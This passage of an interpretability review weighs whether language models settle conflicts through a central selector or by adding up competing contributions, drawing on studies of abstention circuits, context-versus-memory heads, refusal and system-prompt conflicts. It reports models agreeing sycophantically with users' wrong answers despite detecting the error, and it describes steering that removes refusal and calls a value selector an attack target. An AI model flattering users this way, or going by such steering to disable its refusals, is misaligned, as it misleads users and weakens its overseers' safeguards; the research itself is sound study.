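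A large difference appeared only at scaling factors of ten or more. When the researchers multiplied the answer-promoting components by 1,000, false abstentions fell below 1%, but applying the same factor to the abstention-promoting components left false answers at 26.3%, barely below the starting rate. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention-promoting components are too weak to guarantee abstention by themselves.

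A simpler explanation is that a component amplified a thousandfold swamps everything else in the residual stream, so later layers receive almost no information about the question. The model's top token may then be close to arbitrary. Only 17 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more count as abstaining, so an arbitrary token would almost always count as an answer. Breaking the model this way would eliminate false abstentions and preserve false answers, whichever components the researchers amplified.

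The results for single models mostly fit this explanation. In Qwen 3.5 9B, for example, the rate of false answers fell from 12.7% to 6.7% at a factor of three, then returned to 12.7% at a factor of ten and stayed there. Gemma 3 12B is an exception, since its rate fell from 27.9% to 10.8%. Amplifying randomly chosen components by the same factors would help test the explanation, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a random control only for the removals.

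### Why a sparse circuit need not be a selector

Removing a small set of components can change a decision even when the model has no central selector and simply adds up contributions from all its components. Suppose 1,000 components contribute to a margin, and 50 of them contribute far more than the rest. Removing those 50 could reverse the decision even if every component writes its contribution without comparing anything, and the circuit would be sparse because some pushes are much larger than others.

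The circuit may therefore consist of the competing components themselves. In one published example, Llama 3.2 3B answered "Yes" to an open research question about monitoring multiple sclerosis. The layer 19 MLP contributed +8.27 toward answering, more than the final margin of +7.94. Two later MLPs contributed −2.29 and −2.73, too little to change the result.

In another example, the circuit lost. Ministral 3B read a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's leading figures lost their seats, and then had to say whose key figures had returned to parliament. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, a clear push to abstain. The final margin was +1.37, so everything outside the circuit must have contributed about +6.6. A central selector would not normally be outvoted by the parts it selects between. (The model replied that Labour's key figures did not return. This counts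 as a false answer, although it corrects the mistake in the question.)

In Llama 3 models, Nam and colleagues found several sparse sets of heads that overlapped little and were each sufficient for the same task. A head could help or interfere depending on which other heads were active. Over ten repeated fits on a syntax task, fewer than 2% of heads helped every time. Finding one sparse set that can do a task therefore doesn't show that the model has only one. Nguyen and colleagues' circuits were more stable across repeated fits, though each fit started from the same shortlist.

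A small neural network trained on the separate contributions of the circuit's components correctly decided whether a model should answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. It also reduced false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network trained on components outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the circuit contains useful information that the model partly loses when it adds the contributions together.

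Logistic regression, which adds up the contributions with new weights and applies a threshold, achieved 10.6 of the 12.2 percentage points of this improvement. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require anything like a selector, and a better-weighted tug of war would fix many of the errors. For two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, the small network improved accuracy on two new benchmarks by an average of 6.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues report no removal or amplification results for these models, so the causal evidence covers only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

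A selector would have to respond to the strength of both sides and then change how much the losing side contributes, rather than only adding to the sum. One could test for this by artificially strengthening the push to answer and checking whether the abstaining components contribute less.

### What an additive breakdown can miss

The breakdown of the margin holds the final rescaling step fixed, although removing a component would change it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's estimated contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. The difference was zero in a version of the model that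 they had retrained to work without this rescaling. The same problem helps explain why Rushing and Nanda saw apparent self-repair even in last-layer heads, which have no later components to compensate for them.

This error affects the size of the gap between the two leading logits more than it affects which one is higher. Rescaling multiplies both by the same positive number, so apart from any fixed biases, it can't change their order.

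A larger problem is that each contribution covers only a component's direct path to the output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that later heads can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, so the earlier head's true effect may even have the opposite sign. An MLP can also turn a signal unrelated to the answer into support for it. These errors are worst for early layers. The gates avoid this problem because closing one changes the input to every later layer. The problem still affects the running totals that appear to show commitment building up early.

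Opposite signs don't always mean that two components are competing, either. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a small model in which later components erase what an early head wrote, apparently to free up space in the residual stream. Suppose the early head's output happens to add 4 to a margin, other components use that output, and a later one then erases it, adding −4. The breakdown would look like a tug of war, even though the later component was only clearing output that had already been used.

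Contributions also add up in logits but not in probabilities, as *IG-Lens* (2026) notes. Adding 1 to the margin raises the answering token's share of the two tokens' combined probability from 50% to 73% if the margin starts at 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% if it starts at 4. A component that supplies half the margin therefore doesn't supply half the probability.

Finally, the margin compares only the best token on each side. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, describe a question whose correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 24%, "C" 13% and "St" 12%, all of which could begin a correct name. It chose "Mos", which had 31% and began a wrong answer. Abstaining could lose in the same way if its probability were split between "I" and "Unfortunately". The margin would correctly predict that the model would answer,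 but it would not show that abstaining had the higher total probability.

### Later layers have the last push

In all ten models, answer-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones over the first 60%, 70% and 80% of the layers. The running total of their pushes also rose until about 80% of the layers, whether or not the model ended up abstaining. When a model correctly abstained, the total then fell sharply below zero. When it answered an unanswerable question, the total kept rising until about 90% and then fell. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the features that oppose answering seem to be on by default.

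Abstention-promoting components only tend to come later than answer-promoting ones. The gap between their average positions was 13% to 14% of the model's depth in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, but only 2%, or less than one layer, in Gemma 3 4B. An outside push before the late layers can also change the outcome. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, made Qwen3-4B abstain more by changing its middle layers.

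The order of layers limits how they can compete. Within a single token, a late layer can oppose an early one but not the reverse. This is closer to the fixed priority of Brooks's robots than to mutual inhibition.

Transformers only partly resemble the robots with fixed priority. A higher layer in one of those robots can replace a lower layer's output, but a late transformer layer can only add to the sum. Later layers therefore act last but don't always determine the result. In the World Cup example, the late components contributed −4, which was not enough to reverse the earlier total of +5. Training can also adjust early layers to what late layers usually do, but this happens over many examples, not during a single decision.

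Late opposition to a leading option also occurs outside abstention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that late MLPs tend to lower the score of whichever token is most likely. This opposition could be a response to the earlier layers, as with the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, or an independent push in the other direction. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives some support to the second possibility, since it found that layers in the second half of a model refine the current prediction mostly independently of one another. Nguyen and colleagues call the late components corrective, but their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

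Some of the early push toward answering may come from a general boost to common words that often begin an answer, such as "The", rather than from a commitment to answer. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), early layers promote common tokens as a first guess, and later layers revise the guess as they incorporate more of the context.

### How a choice persists in the text

Late layers can influence early ones once the model has produced a token, because every layer can use that token when the model computes the next one. Only the chosen token appears in the text, however narrow its lead. In the World Cup example, if the model picks "Brazil", the text doesn't show that "I" was more than a third as likely.

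*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) shows how this can lock in a mistake. It used yes/no questions that a model could not reliably answer without working through several steps. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98% of the time, before working through any steps. When the first word was wrong, the explanation that followed had to be wrong too. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) likewise found that models are more uncertain at the first invented token than at the ones that follow from it. But a model can still start to answer and then change direction, which happened in most of the cases where the sign of Nguyen and colleagues' margin did not match the full reply.

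The text may carry a choice forward better than the model's internal activity does. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the current prediction but had little effect on later ones. Late layers therefore seem to affect the rest of a reply mainly through the token they help to choose. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) similarly argues that a small model tends to continue in the language it starts in because each new token follows text already written in that language, not because the model retains information from the prompt. Depending on the scene, 4 to 11 of 32 continuations by a small Qwen model still switched language, mostly to Chinese.

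An answer earlier in the text doesn't always make a model more likely to give the same answer again. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted a "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to another question about chess. The inserted answer had an effect in all 22 models tested, and removing a single direction from the residual stream eliminated at least 83% of the effect. But in 15 of the 19 models with chat training, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for more than half of the question pairs.

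Some of these reversals are reasonable, since calling chess a sport is a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Others depend on the role the model is playing. In one Qwen3 model, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for only 12% of pairs when the model answered as a survey respondent, but for 81% when it answered as an assistant. In the extended basal ganglia model, feedback through the thalamus always supports the action already under way. By contrast, the text a transformer has written can push the next choice either way, depending on how the later computation uses it.

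## Whether the same components settle different conflicts

The commit–abstain circuit deals with one conflict, whether to answer or decline. If a transformer had a central selector, the components that matter in one conflict should also matter in very different ones.

### Memory against context

The best-studied conflict arises when a prompt contradicts a fact the model memorised in training. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for Poland's capital. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 attention heads, they measured how much each head raised the logit of the memorised answer relative to the one in the prompt. They picked out a "memory head" in layer 15, which favoured answers like "Warsaw", and an "in-context head" in layer 19, which favoured answers like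 "London".

Without intervention, the model gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the capital given in the prompt 26% of the time. When the researchers multiplied the memory head's values by −0.7, those figures became 4% and 86%. A negative multiplier reverses the head's effect instead of removing it, so this result shows how much the head can change the answers but doesn't establish how much it normally affects them. Strengthening the head in its usual direction raised memorised answers only to 50%.

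The memory head's weights mainly promote geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to facts about other subjects, the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones. The head therefore seems to supply one of the competing answers, the name of a capital, rather than choose between them.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covered more subjects, using 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small favoured the false answer 96% of the time. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of the opposition to it. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, but did little to promote "Apple". The same two heads oppose the right name in the sentences about Mary and John.

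When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five, true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads raised them from 30% to 50%. The same pair of heads therefore matters in two tasks, but opposes the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. Copy suppression would produce both effects without depending on which answer is correct.

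### False statements or copied words

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these heads suppress only false statements or any copied words. The researchers changed the first sentence of each prompt so that it was true. Strengthening the heads then made true answers rarer, whereas strengthening heads that suppress only falsehoods should have made little difference. With the heads' attention multiplied by ten, both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia's other answers were mostly "the" or "also".

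They also found a reason why strengthening the heads had seemed to improve factual recall. Suppressing the false word helped most when GPT-2 could copy the true one from the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as "Apple" is in "Apple A5". With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts. For the other prompts, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time and neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time.

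The heads' effects also depended on the category of answer. In GPT-2 Small, each of the main heads supported either the true or the false answer across all categories, though with varying strength. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads mattered only for certain categories, and two supported the false answer in some categories and the true one in others. Those two had an average effect near zero, so an analysis of the whole dataset would probably miss them. Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised by category as models grow, but they compared only two models, which also differ in architecture.

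Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work in Llama 3.1 8B and found that heads specialised much less in either the true or the false answer. A single head in layer 27 strongly supported the false answer, while several heads supported the true one. This is compatible with the finding about Pythia, since a head can be selective about subjects without always supporting the same side.

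Dotsinski and colleagues also found that the original intervention did not work for subjects that were rare in the original dataset, where vehicles and computers accounted for more than half of the GPT-2 prompts. A central selector should be less sensitive to the subject, because in the basal ganglia model the same selector can be used for finding berries and for finding seeds.

### The same conflict after chat training

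A conflict can keep the same components even when its usual outcome changes. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared the base and chat versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For each version, they ranked heads by how strongly a small change in the head's output would shift the balance between the memorised answer and the one in the prompt. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index:

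J = heads in both sets / heads in either set

If two sets of ten heads share eight, they contain twelve different heads, so J is 8/12, or 0.67. The top-ten sets for the base and chat versions had J values from 0.67 to 0.82, so they shared eight or nine heads. Two random sets of ten would share less than one head on average.

Yet the Llama base model followed a one-sentence falsehood 68% of the time, and the chat model 26%. When the researchers embedded the falsehood in a passage with supporting details, both followed it more than 95% of the time. Pandere and colleagues conclude that chat training leaves most of the circuit in place but changes how strongly the existing heads act.

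Suppressing the five strongest context heads reduced the base models' reliance on the prompt by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing five random late-layer heads changed almost nothing. This is good evidence for a stable circuit, but only for one kind of conflict.

Related conflicts also seem to involve late attention heads. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that a small group of heads in the upper layers resolves conflicts between an image and a model's memory. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) places the conflict in models that have memorised contradictory facts in the last few layers. It tentatively suggests that separate circuits retrieve the different facts and the strongest signal determines the answer, with no universal circuit for handling conflicts. Both papers point to late layers, but the heads involved may differ. Late heads are also close to the output,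 so many of them will affect any answer directly.

### How much overlap to expect

Two lists of important heads will share a few by chance. If each list contains the top *K* of a model's *N* heads, the expected overlap between random lists is

K² / N

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared the top attention heads for two tasks. One measured sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong answer to a trivia question, and the other presented true and false statements. Pandey used different questions for the two tasks and ranked the heads by how much their output changed between the correct and incorrect versions of each task. The number of heads selected for each task was close to the square root of the model's total, so chance would produce about one shared head. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the tasks shared 40% to 87% of their top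 heads.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) provides a comparison from a case without conflict. It ranked the heads that matter when a model infers a task from written instructions and when it infers one from examples, with 20 heads in each list. The table compares the overlaps between lists with those expected by chance. The chance value in the last row was calculated for this report.

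| Tasks compared | Model | Heads in each list | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and true or false statements (Pandey) | Gemma 2 2B | 15 of 208 | 13 | 1.1 |
| Sycophancy and being told to lie (Pandey) | Gemma 2 2B | 15 of 208 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Sycophancy and a task that needs no judgement of correctness (Pandey) | Gemma 2 2B | 15 of 208 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Sycophancy and true or false statements (Pandey) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 of 1,024 | 21 | 1.0 |
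| Instructions and examples (*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*) | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 of 1,024 | 4 | 0.4 |

Chance overlap is too low a baseline, because some heads are probably useful for almost any task. Instructions and examples don't conflict, yet they share ten times as many top heads as expected by chance. In Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy shares only one more head with instructed lying than with the task that needs no judgement of correctness. General usefulness is a less likely explanation for the 13 shared heads in the first row.

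Pandey interprets these heads as carrying a signal that a statement is wrong. Silencing them in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. On this reading, the model detects the user's mistake but agrees anyway, and the heads push the model toward disagreement. That would make them one side of a tug of war rather than a central selector. Silencing a selector used for both tasks should also have affected performance on both.

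The same head can serve different functions in different conflicts. In five models, some of the same heads ranked highly when the user offered an opinion with no correct answer. But the direction for agreeing with opinions was nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14, whereas the cosine between the sycophancy and factual directions was between 0.43 and 0.81. Silencing the heads had small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions. A list of top heads doesn't show whether two conflicts share a signal or have different signals that pass through the same head.

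### Refusal and sycophancy in one model

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses harmful requests and how it acts sycophantically when instructed to. Starting from a direction in the residual stream that researchers had already found for each behaviour, they looked for the connections that produce the signal along that direction and the later connections that carry the effect of steering to the reply. A connection here is one component's contribution to the input of a later one.

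The refusal signal needed 699 of 260,956 possible connections to recover 98.8% of its strength. A sycophancy signal in the same layer needed 16,451 connections from the same pool to pass the study's threshold of 85%. For another sycophancy signal, measured while the model writes its reply, even the largest circuit tested, with 14,656 connections, did not reach the threshold.

For both behaviours, the signals affected the replies mainly through a small number of connections. Steering against refusal cut refusals from 98% to 3%, and still cut them to 9% when its effect could pass through only 8,000 chosen connections. With a random set of the same size, refusals stayed at 98%. For sycophancy, 2,998 connections carried nearly all the effect of steering.

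Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu do not report how many connections the two behaviours share. Random sets the same size as the two circuits that produce the signals (699 and 16,451 connections) would share about 44 connections (699 × 16,451 / 260,956), or 6% of the refusal circuit. This baseline is probably too low, because both circuits have to form complete paths from the input to the same layer. A fair control would use random circuits that meet the same requirement.

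Even heavy overlap between the routes that carry steering would be weaker evidence for a selector, because the model may not rely on those routes without steering. When the researchers replaced only the sycophancy signal with its value from a non-sycophantic run, they removed 30% of the natural difference in preference, whereas replacing the model's entire state at that layer removed 81%. Much of ordinary sycophancy therefore lies outside the direction whose effects they had traced.

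### Recognising harm and refusing

Recognising a harmful request and refusing it also seem to be separate steps. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as cited in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), found that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal after it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in gpt-oss. The two are therefore mostly separate but probably somewhat related, since random directions in a 3,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

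Son and colleagues, by contrast, found that refusals caused by harm and refusals caused by missing knowledge have similar directions. Together, these results suggest that separate detectors feed a partly shared refusal response. In the basal ganglia model, these detectors would be several sources of salience for one channel.

### System prompt against user

Conflicts between instructions are closer to the choices an AI agent faces. A developer might use the system prompt, the standing instructions for a chat, to require one format while the user demands another. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 such conflicts, including JSON (a data format) against plain English. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt 10% of the time, and the model that followed it most often did so 96% of the time.

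Probes, simple classifiers, were trained to predict the winner from a model's activations. In Llama, the best probe was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for a classifier that saw only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions. Probes trained on one category of conflict mostly failed on the others, though they should have worked if one selector represented the winner in the same way every time. In Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 68% within a category and 50% across categories, which is chance. In gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 65% and 56%.

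Steering results give some support to the opposite view. Balp-Straffon and colleagues averaged the probe directions for four conflicts in Llama. Adding the average to the residual stream raised obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53%. At a slightly lower strength, obedience was 40% with the average and between 11% and 26% with the separate directions. The four conflicts may therefore share something that averaging brings out.

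But the researchers tested the average only on the four conflicts that had supplied it, so it may just combine four directions, each specific to one conflict. In the conflict between JSON and plain English, steering produced 85% obedience when the system prompt asked for plain English, but almost none when it asked for JSON. A direction that represented the system prompt's authority should have worked in both cases, so this one may partly push the model toward ordinary prose.

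*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on conflicts between system and user and on conflicts between sources of different social standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, or a majority and a minority. The probe directions for the three kinds of social conflict were similar to one another, but their cosines with the system-user direction were near zero or slightly negative. This suggests that the model has no single way of representing which side wins.

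However, probes can have low cosines with each other without detecting different mechanisms. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained three kinds of probe to predict the same outcomes in the same model, and the average cosines between them were only 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. Zeng's comparison avoids part of this problem by using one kind of probe throughout.

Zeng also added up how much the words of each instruction contributed, through attention, to the logit of the first token in the reply. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 26% of the system–user prompts and 16% of the prompts that set a majority against a minority. In those cases, the system prompt supported the chosen token 11% of the time, whereas the majority supported it 72% of the time. These sums describe a tug of war over the first token, but they can't show whether an earlier selector had already changed the strength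 of each side.

### Shared tools and shared selectors

Heads that copy words, move information to the end of a prompt or set the format of a reply will matter in many conflicts without settling any of them. L10H7 is the clearest example. These general functions probably also explain much of the modest overlap between unrelated tasks.

Amplifying a head can help distinguish a selector from a head that favours one side. An amplified selector should help whichever option has more support, while an amplified head of the other kind should always help the side it favours. Pandere and colleagues amplified or suppressed context heads and memory heads in six models, and all 36 interventions moved the models' reliance on the prompt in the predicted direction, so these heads behaved as if each favoured one side.

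Some heads are less one-sided, and they are better candidates for a shared selector. Pandere and colleagues give each head a score between −1 and 1:

S = (pull toward context − pull toward memory) / (|pull toward context| + |pull toward memory|)

A head that pulls equally hard toward both answers scores 0. Earlier work that the paper cites found that the most influential heads often both copy from the prompt and retrieve facts. Such a head could score near 0 without comparing the two answers.

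Separate studies have examined Llama 3.1 8B in conflicts between facts and false statements, between accuracy and agreement, and between system and user. No study seems to have tested whether ablating the heads that matter in one of these conflicts affects the others. Such a test would need a control group of heads that matter just as much for tasks without a conflict. Otherwise, damage to a general-purpose copying head could be mistaken for damage to a selector.

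## What each picture implies for competition among values

Developers usually want an AI agent to balance several values, such as finishing a task, being honest and protecting the user's privacy. If a central selector settles conflicts, one value wins and the others drop out. If the values' influences add up, even the weakest can affect the outcome. The two arrangements can lead to different actions, and they predict different results when researchers weaken or strengthen one value.

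### Values that bid for actions

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people acquire values. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the idea of telling a joke. With repetition, these thoughts become a lasting influence that favours spending time with friends.

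In Pope and Turner's account, a shard that formed around drinking juice, for example, bids for plans that the person expects to lead to juice, and it may bid against plans that don't. When several shards are active, the brain has to combine their bids into one coherent plan. Pope and Turner give no formula for this, so it remains open whether two moderate bids can outweigh a strong one.

Shards that bid for and against the same plan seem to compete additively. But the Alignment Forum's reference page *Shard Theory*, which also applies the theory to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, suggests that shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough to model as negotiators. Negotiation could produce outcomes that neither adding up the bids nor using a central selector would, such as one shard giving way now in return for getting its way later.

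### Bids to the basal ganglia

Popular accounts of the basal ganglia also describe decisions as bidding, but with different bidders. Scott Alexander's blog post *Guyenet On Motivation* (2018) quotes *The Hungry Brain*, in which Stephan Guyenet explains how a lamprey decides what to do. Each region of its pallium, the counterpart of our cortex, is responsible for one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing, and bases the strength of its bid on the lamprey's surroundings and internal state.

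In everyday language, the disinhibition model is that the striatum selects the strongest bid. Each bid is for a behaviour rather than a value. A lamprey's bid for fleeing might be strong because a predator is near, because the lamprey is injured, or both, so a single bid can already combine several motives.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, later built a theory of human willpower on this picture. In *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower*, three processes send evidence to the basal ganglia, which weigh it and choose an action. One process favours staying still, another favours whatever has brought the most reward, and the third is conscious reasoning.

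Several of these processes can support the same action. If their evidence is independent, Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Imagine that the first process favours staying in bed by 8 to 1, while past reward favours getting up by 3 to 1 and conscious reasoning favours it by 4 to 1. Neither of the last two could overcome the first alone. Together they favour getting up by 12 to 1, which leaves final odds of 12 to 8 for getting up. (The numbers are invented.)

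Alexander supports the theory with the effects of drugs. Very high doses of antipsychotics, which reduce dopamine, can leave a patient sitting motionless, while stimulants help people study but also make them fidget. These effects fit the theory, but most would also occur if dopamine simply made the basal ganglia release any action more easily, so they don't show whether support from different processes is summed.

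In *Valence & Normativity*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies addition to the parts of a single thought. In his account, one part of the brain generates thoughts and another gives each a valence, a number for how good or bad it seems. If the thought of getting up has a positive valence, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If the valence is negative, another thought replaces the thought of getting up.

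Byrnes proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted sum over its parts. Going to the gym can therefore seem good to someone thinking about a New Year's resolution and bad to someone thinking about the noise and the smell.

A simple sum has trouble with some thoughts, such as the idea of defeating an enemy, which people enjoy even though they dislike the enemy. Byrnes rewrote this part of the argument in June 2026 and now applies the sum only to a learned guess about valence, which innate drives can override. In Byrnes's wider model, the addition comes first, and then a separate part of the brain, the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes the final judgement.

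| Account | What makes the bids | How support combines | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Learned values | Bids for and against plans, with no set formula | No separate part |
| Guyenet's lamprey | Brain regions for different behaviours | Each region makes one bid based on the situation | The striatum |
| Alexander's theory of willpower | Three mental processes | Evidence adds up | The basal ganglia |
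| Byrnes's model | Parts of a thought | Roughly a weighted sum | The hypothalamus and brainstem |

### Three values and two actions

The rule for combining bids can change what an agent does. Suppose an agent can either ask for permission (action X) or go ahead with a task (action Y). Caution (value A) adds 3 points to X, while finishing the task (value B) and saving the user's time (value C) each add 2 points to Y.

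If the strongest value wins outright, A beats B and C, and the agent asks for permission. If the agent adds up the support for each action, Y beats X by 4 to 3, and the agent goes ahead. Weaker values can therefore win together only if the agent adds up their support. Under the first rule, A would still beat a hundred values that each gave 2 points to Y.

Summation also makes compromise possible. A third action might be to do the safe part of the task and ask about the rest. If A gives it 2 points and B and C give it 1.5 each, its total of 5 is higher than that of either other action. If A had sole control, the agent would still choose X, because A gives X more points.

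Experiments that set only two values against each other can't distinguish these rules. If value A is stronger than B and stronger than C, it wins each pairing whether or not the agent sums the support for each option. The rules can disagree only when B and C oppose A together.

### Adding values before selecting an action

Gurney and colleagues designed the basal ganglia model to select among actions, not values, and an action's salience can already be a sum of several motives. The model's central selector therefore doesn't by itself predict that A wins.

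The foraging robot worked this way, with hunger and fear both feeding into the salience of picking up a cylinder. If values A, B and C fed into two channels in the same way, Y would have a salience of 4 and X a salience of 3, so the selector would release Y. In Bogacz and Gurney's model, too, the cortex adds up evidence before the basal ganglia select an action.

Actions can therefore be selected centrally even if values compete additively. If selection is clean, the agent doesn't partly ask for permission while going ahead. But value A still affected the decision by narrowing the margin, and it would have won without C.

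This also limits what we can learn from the circuits in earlier sections. A component that suppresses every reply except one would select among replies, but several values could still have added to that reply's strength beforehand.

### What would differ in practice

The table applies the example to three arrangements. In the third, the values act directly on a shared output that can vary by degrees, as the vectors did in Arkin's robot. The answers are inferences from the definitions.

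| Question | Strongest value wins | Values add, then one action wins | Values add all the way to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers read off the winning value in one place? | Yes, at the selector | No, only the winning action | No, only the total |
| Do losing values affect behaviour? | Not unless one overtakes the winner | Yes, they can change which action wins | Yes, they also change how the agent acts |
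| What if C is removed? | No change | The agent asks instead of going ahead | The net push changes direction |
| What if A rises from 3 to 3.5? | No change | No change, but the margin halves | The push toward going ahead halves |
| Is there a single point of failure? | The selector | The selector | No, but one value can dominate |

Removing a value can be misleading in either case. If the strongest value alone decides, removing C changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that C never matters, even though it could still control the agent in situations that don't activate A or B. Under summation, removing C reverses the decision, which could make C look like the most important value even though A is stronger.

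Strengthening a value slightly is more informative when behaviour is random, as it usually is in language models. If the points were logits for two tokens, Y's lead of 1 would give it a 73% chance. Raising A from 3 to 3.5 would reduce that to 62%, although Y would still be ahead. But a selector with noisy inputs would also produce gradual changes, so they don't prove summation.

A central selector is a single point of failure because every action depends on it. *Guyenet On Motivation* describes Jim, a former miner with abulia, a loss of will. Abulia is typically associated with damage to the basal ganglia and related circuits. Jim ate only when someone prompted him, and sometimes kept raising the spoon to his mouth for two minutes after the plate was empty. Guyenet attributes this to the basal ganglia having become insensitive to bids. Loss of the urgency signal could also explain why Jim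 did not begin to act, so the case doesn't show that a selector had failed.

Losing any one part of an additive system need not stop the whole system, and self-repair can sometimes compensate for the missing contribution. But a single value can dominate if training or an attacker makes it strong enough. For example, at 4.1 points, A would outweigh B and C combined.

A selector among values would give people trying to make an agent safe a convenient place to monitor which value was in control, but it would also be an obvious target for attack. Under summation, they would have to monitor combinations of values, because a harmful value that is never the strongest could still determine an action if other values happened to support the same action.

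### A maze network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find competing goals inside a trained network. It studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, supervised the project. The network had 3.5 million parameters and was convolutional, a design for processing images, rather than a transformer.

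During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes toward the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two places forked, always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. Basing the prediction on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, raised accuracy to 82.4%.

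The network was more attracted to the cheese when the cheese was closer, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. This fits shard theory's claim that situations activate values, but it also fits a selector that receives a stronger bid when the cheese is near.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the location of the cheese. (Here a channel is a grid of activations, not a channel of the basal ganglia model.) They replaced the activity in all 11 with activity from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

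Changing one of the 32,768 activations at that point could redirect the network toward a chosen location. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so there must have been other cheese-tracking circuits. The network therefore held information about this goal in several parts, with no single point of failure.

Mini and colleagues also tried to weaken and strengthen each goal. They calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right vector" made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

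In a simple sum, adding and subtracting the cheese vector would have opposite effects. Perhaps the cheese signal was already as strong as it could usefully be. Subtracting the vector also often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have removed information about the cheese's location rather than the tendency to pursue it.

Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. This looks like two separate contributions adding up, but a selector between the goals could produce the same result because both changes favour the corner. The study found parts of the network that represent one goal, but did not determine how the network decides between two.

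### Value conflicts inside language models

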